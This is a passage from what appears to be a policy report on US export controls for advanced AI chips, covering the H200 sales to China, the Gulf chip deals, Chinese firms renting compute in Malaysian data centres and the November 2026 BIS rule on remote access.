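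Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains what this reasoning implies for the controls. Biden's officials kept a fixed performance limit while American chips improved. Trump's officials argued that a fixed limit would hand the Chinese market to Huawei as soon as Huawei could match it. Under a sliding scale, the alternative, the United States sells China something a little better than the best Chinese chip and raises the limit as Huawei catches up. This might well hurt Huawei's sales, but it would always give Chinese AI developers better hardware than their own country could make.

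Some supporters of the sales doubted that the chips were as dangerous as critics claimed. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* argued that critics were assuming superintelligence was near, even though AI progress appeared to have plateaued. But AI progress continued rapidly through 2026, and a lead in compute looks more valuable now than it did when Trump approved the H200.

### The case against selling

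Critics argue that China is short of compute, so each chip Nvidia sells there eases the shortage. CNAS considered the H200 significantly better than anything China could get domestically. Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts", and Senator Elizabeth Warren said it could turbocharge China's pursuit of military dominance.

The military argument against the sales applies even if Nvidia sells only to civilian buyers, because they could pass the chips on or run military work on them. The Council on Foreign Relations cites research showing that the Chinese military is actively seeking Nvidia chips. Alibaba and Tencent, two of the approved customers, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Being on the list doesn't prove that either would use H200s for the armed forces, but it makes the approvals awkward for a policy that was supposed to admit only vetted commercial buyers. Tian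 (2026), in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, argued that public evidence of security problems was growing despite official endorsements of the company.

Critics also thought the sales would not achieve their purpose, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry regardless of what Washington did. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of trade disruption had pushed the United States into a deal for chips China did not want. It also expressed doubt that the chips would fundamentally change China's computing power, which is a reason to consider the deal foolish rather than dangerous.

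The objection to the fee is that it doesn't serve the purpose of an export control. If a chip would help the Chinese military, a payment to the US Treasury doesn't reduce the danger, and if it wouldn't, there is little reason to require a licence. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that the H20 is unlikely to transform Chinese AI and that the greater concern is that the government will start using licences as leverage over private companies. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist quoted by Fortune, called the deal "ruinous for a functioning export control regime". The deal could also weaken cooperation with allies, since it is harder to ask the Netherlands to give up sales to China for security while Washington takes a percentage of US companies' sales there.

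ITIF disliked the fee for the opposite reason. It wanted Nvidia to win customers from Huawei, and the 25% fee either raises the price of an H200 or reduces what Nvidia earns from it. A government that believed the dependence argument would want the chips as cheap as possible.

### What happened to both arguments in 2026

Selling chips to China could make it dependent on American technology only if China bought them, and in 2026 it mostly didn't. Huang had warned that American controls would give Huawei a protected market, but after January much of that protection came from the Chinese government. It could let companies import enough H200s to fill urgent gaps while reserving most of the market for domestic suppliers. Washington had also given China good reason to do this by banning the H20 and then allowing it again within three months. The possibility that the US might cut off sales again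 gave Washington leverage, but it also gave Chinese buyers a strong incentive to find other suppliers.

In December 2026, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, was already using Huawei's Ascend 950 to handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. DeepSeek also published the code, which should make it easier for other developers to switch to Huawei's chips. But running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training.

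The revenue argument also looks weak. Nvidia's total revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $57 billion, with almost nothing from the H20, so the company did not need another $2.4 billion to pay for research. The government's 25% share of that $2.4 billion would have been around $600 million.

The critics have better evidence about Chinese capacity. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, but the estimate fits with other evidence that Huawei cannot make enough chips. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved were more than four times what Kessler had expected Huawei to produce in all of 2025. Even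 the small deliveries were useful. Several Chinese companies now had about 10,000 H200s each, and DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much difference American policy could still make by comparing the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies under two policies. In the stricter one, Washington withdraws the H200 licences and also cracks down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

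| Policy | American lead in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

The strict policy leaves the United States further ahead in both cases, but the benefit is much larger if China struggles to make its own chips. Rhodium Group did not separate the effect of the H200 licences from the other measures, so its figures don't show how much those sales matter on their own. The figures also don't show whether strict controls would make Chinese chipmaking grow faster, as Huang and other supporters of sales expect. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment at home.

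It is unclear whether chips for China come at the expense of American buyers. Twenty security experts raised this concern in a July 2025 letter opposing the H20 decision, quoted in *Trump caving on Nvidia H20 export curbs*. They calculated that projected American data-centre demand would need 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, and warned that Chinese orders could raise prices for US companies. Each H200 also uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which has been scarce and which Nvidia could have put into newer chips. The effect on American buyers depends on whether Nvidia made extra H200s for China or sold existing stock, and the licensing figures don't show which it did. If 600,000 H200s really were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, neither American nor Chinese developers were benefiting from them.

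## Which other countries could get the chips once the rule was gone?

When the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, the older controls applied again. Buyers in India, Poland and Switzerland went back to needing no licence, while those in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia still needed one, because both countries were among the forty or so that the controls had covered before the rule. With the tiers gone, the two Gulf states had to negotiate for chips. In June 2025, Rishi Iyengar posted on Bluesky that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told a US-India business forum, "Earlier countries get a better deal". Lutnick was talking about trade and tariffs, but the Gulf states had also asked for chips early, and by July 2026 the UAE had better terms than the diffusion rule would have given it.

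### The Gulf agreements

During Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the United States announced deals to let the UAE and Saudi Arabia import potentially more than a million advanced chips, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* gives the Emirati terms as 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for the state-backed company G42, and a data-centre campus with 5 gigawatts of power. Most of the rest would go to American cloud companies, according to Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?*

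Those terms gave American companies control of most of the chips, but the chips would still be in the Gulf. An unnamed official quoted by Just Security said the world's most powerful AI training facility in 2029 might be in the UAE rather than the United States. Biden's officials had written the diffusion rule partly to prevent that. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Oman Observer, respected the administration's wish for AI everywhere to run on American technology. But he worried that the United States might send AI development overseas, as it had once done with its energy industry.

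Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved no large chip shipment to the Gulf until November 2025, when it licensed 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company.

| | G42 (UAE) | Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
|---|---|---|
| Sought or announced | 100,000 chips a year | 600,000 chips over three years |
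| Licensed in November 2025 | Enough for a 100-megawatt data centre | Enough for a 100-megawatt data centre |
| Delivered by mid-July 2026 | A "first batch" of undisclosed size | At least some, in December 2025 |

The department reportedly granted the licences only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, and it attached security and reporting requirements. G42's reported ties to Huawei worried officials and members of Congress. Before the approvals, the UAE's national security adviser had paid half a billion dollars for a stake in a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had started with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. That sequence doesn't prove that the stake bought the licences, but the doubt it raises is a drawback of negotiating access case by case. Even a flawed published limit on chips applies equally to all governments, whether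 or not they have business with the president's family.

On July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department gave up most of its control over chip sales to the UAE. It moved the country into the same export category as America's long-standing allies in Europe and Asia, so G42 could buy millions of chips without a licence. It also removed the security conditions on earlier shipments. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia, though Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company. The administration probably also wanted to reward a vocal supporter in its war with Iran.

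The same war has made the new access less valuable. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. Just Security's contributors assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the capital invested. Under these fairly mild assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States. Saudi Arabia still needed licences, and Just Security expected both it and Israel to ask for the same status as the UAE.

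### A worldwide draft and an offer to India

News reports in March 2026 described a Commerce Department draft that would have brought back worldwide licensing, ten months after the department condemned the diffusion rule for burdening friendly countries. The department never put the draft into force. The rule BIS issued in November instead requires licences for certain countries and for one use of the chips.

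While Commerce worked on its draft, the State Department was promising partners easier access. India joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and its supply chains, in early 2026. New India Abroad reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, also promoted the American AI Exports Program as a way to share American AI with partners around the world. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Pax Silica a "volte-face" from the diffusion rule because it offered trusted partners everything from chips to software and had no licensing requirements.

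For India, the declaration removed the insult of a lower tier but changed little in law, because Indian companies had needed no licence since the diffusion rule lapsed. A declaration is also much easier to revoke than a regulation, so an Indian company planning a data centre for 2028 would have had reason to worry about the reports from the Commerce Department. Carnegie thought the opportunity for American suppliers was narrowing, as India developed its own alternatives and US officials worried about India's dependence on Chinese technology.

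### How a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia

A company in China can use Nvidia chips without importing them. It can rent them from a data centre in, say, the Malaysian state of Johor, and send its training data and code there over the internet. Once the model is trained, the company can download the weights or leave them in Malaysia and use the model there to answer users' questions. The company's distance from the chips hardly matters for training, which can run for weeks with little contact between the customer and the machines. The chips do need to be close to one another, as they are in Johor.

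Export law covered shipping the chip to Malaysia, but not its use by a customer elsewhere. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. BIS also considered it no export when foreign users ran software on American servers without downloading it or receiving its code. This was reasonable when cloud customers mostly rented storage and office software, but by the 2020s it meant that a Chinese developer could legally rent the same processors that Nvidia could not legally send to it.

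On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad. The October 2023 controls already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. But checking who owns the buyer doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips that a Malaysian company has bought.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of rented compute for China's leading AI companies. Parekh calls this route "legal by design" and thinks the US government had good reasons for allowing it. One advantage of rental for Washington is that it can be reversed, because the United States can press a data centre in Johor to cut off a customer but can't recall a chip from Shenzhen.

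That advantage matters only if Washington can cut customers off, and it was unclear whether it had the legal power to do so. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology described cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to avoid the controls on shipments. Congress was considering a bill that would have brought some remote access under export law and required cloud companies to check their customers' identities much more carefully.

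### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, before Congress acted. Jensen Huang had recently resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal that stirred debate over whether Washington was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China (PBS News, *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access*, 2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But lawyers had expected such a rule for some time, so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its substance. The rule stayed in place when Nvidia reinstated Huang after 11 days.

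The bureau's own press release attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not to the bureau (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The bureau's leadership had spent the year speeding up H200 licences for China, which may be why the White House gave the job to others.

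It is an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS will take comments through January 19, 2027, and may revise the rule.

The main provision applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. In H100s, the threshold is

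12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

or about 330 of the newer B200s. This is low for AI training. DeepSeek's V3 model, which was cheap by the standards of its time, needed the equivalent of 32 million TPP.

The rule regulates the supply of chips to the data centre rather than the rental itself, so BIS has narrowed its 2009 position without quite abandoning it. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so an operator that first serves Malaysian banks and later switches its chips to a large Chinese customer needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips.

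A second provision requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It does not cover India, Poland or Switzerland. BIS cited the risk that buyers in the listed countries would divert chips. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore get chips for its data centre in Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, much as it could have under the diffusion rule.

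The provision on data centres also restores some of the control over the UAE that Washington gave up in July. G42 still needs no licence to buy chips for Emirati or American customers, but an exporter now needs one if it knows that G42 will rent a large number of them to a Chinese company. BIS used to review the sale in advance, but now the exporter has to recognise the problem.

BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip if its designer lacks official approval, and the new rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show otherwise. Without this presumption, a Chinese company could have a foreign factory make AI chips under a harmless description.

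### Gaps in the rule

Much depends on what exporters know, and a server company that sells to a Malaysian operator may not know who will rent the machines two years later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls* (2026) makes the general point that the rule closes some of the gaps China has used but leaves questions about enforcement. BIS had too few staff to police the diffusion rule comfortably, and checking how data centres in dozens of countries divide their computing power is harder than counting shipments.

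The threshold also leaves a gap, because BIS adds up computing power only across linked data centres, meaning those that share work and data as one system. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips couldn't exchange results quickly enough to train a large model well, but they could run a finished model quite well, since separate machines can answer separate users.

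There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. Those systems run on the same kinds of chips used to train language models, so an inspector would have to find out what the chips were used for as well as who was renting them.

Data-centre operators have a different complaint. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators that relied on advice BIS gave in 2009 and 2014 now have to consider whether the government thinks they broke the law.

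On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee took up enforcement and questioned Huang, by then chief executive again, about how many advanced chips might have been diverted to China. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) examines what his testimony left unanswered. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is as much power as fifteen of the data centres that Washington licensed for the Gulf in 2025. If the estimate is roughly right, a rule about rented chips addresses only part of China's access.

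### Do the controls have to keep widening?

Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that controls on compute cannot work "without dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into them. He thinks Washington is pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so building the rival it fears. CSIS's *Export Controls* also argues that the controls led China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips, and that Washington should not expand them.

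Mueller is right that the controls have widened. Washington began in 2022 by restricting sales of a short list of chips to one country, and four years later it was regulating whom a Brazilian data centre could serve. Each extension followed because buyers had moved to whatever the previous rules left open. The November rule is unlikely to be the last, since it doesn't cover small and unconnected data centres.

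His second claim is weaker. Mueller himself points out that Beijing set up a $47 billion chip investment fund in May 2024 and has been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's products, so China would probably be building its own chip industry even without the controls. The controls may have made that effort more urgent and given Chinese chipmakers more customers, but it is hard to say how much.

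Scissors and Wong (2026) make the opposite complaint in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, arguing that Washington has been "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". On this view, the controls kept widening because each version was too weak, and a stricter first rule would have needed fewer repairs. That is plausible for remote access, which BIS could have restricted years earlier. It is less convincing for the controls as a whole, because the diffusion rule was meant to close many gaps at once, and its breadth turned allies and industry against it.

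Mueller's argument is stronger for rented chips than for the H200. Beijing could stop H200s at the border, but Chinese companies continued to choose Nvidia's chips in Malaysia, so rentals kept them on American technology, which direct sales mostly failed to do. The new rule gives up that advantage to deny them compute. This seems reasonable while Huawei can't make enough chips to replace what they lose, but less so as Huawei's output grows.

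The first effects were commercial, with customers delaying or cancelling $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by early December, according to SemiAnalysis. It expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China and keep running finished models abroad, which fits a threshold that restricts large clusters much more than small ones. Training at home would require more chips in China, which could make Beijing more willing to admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.
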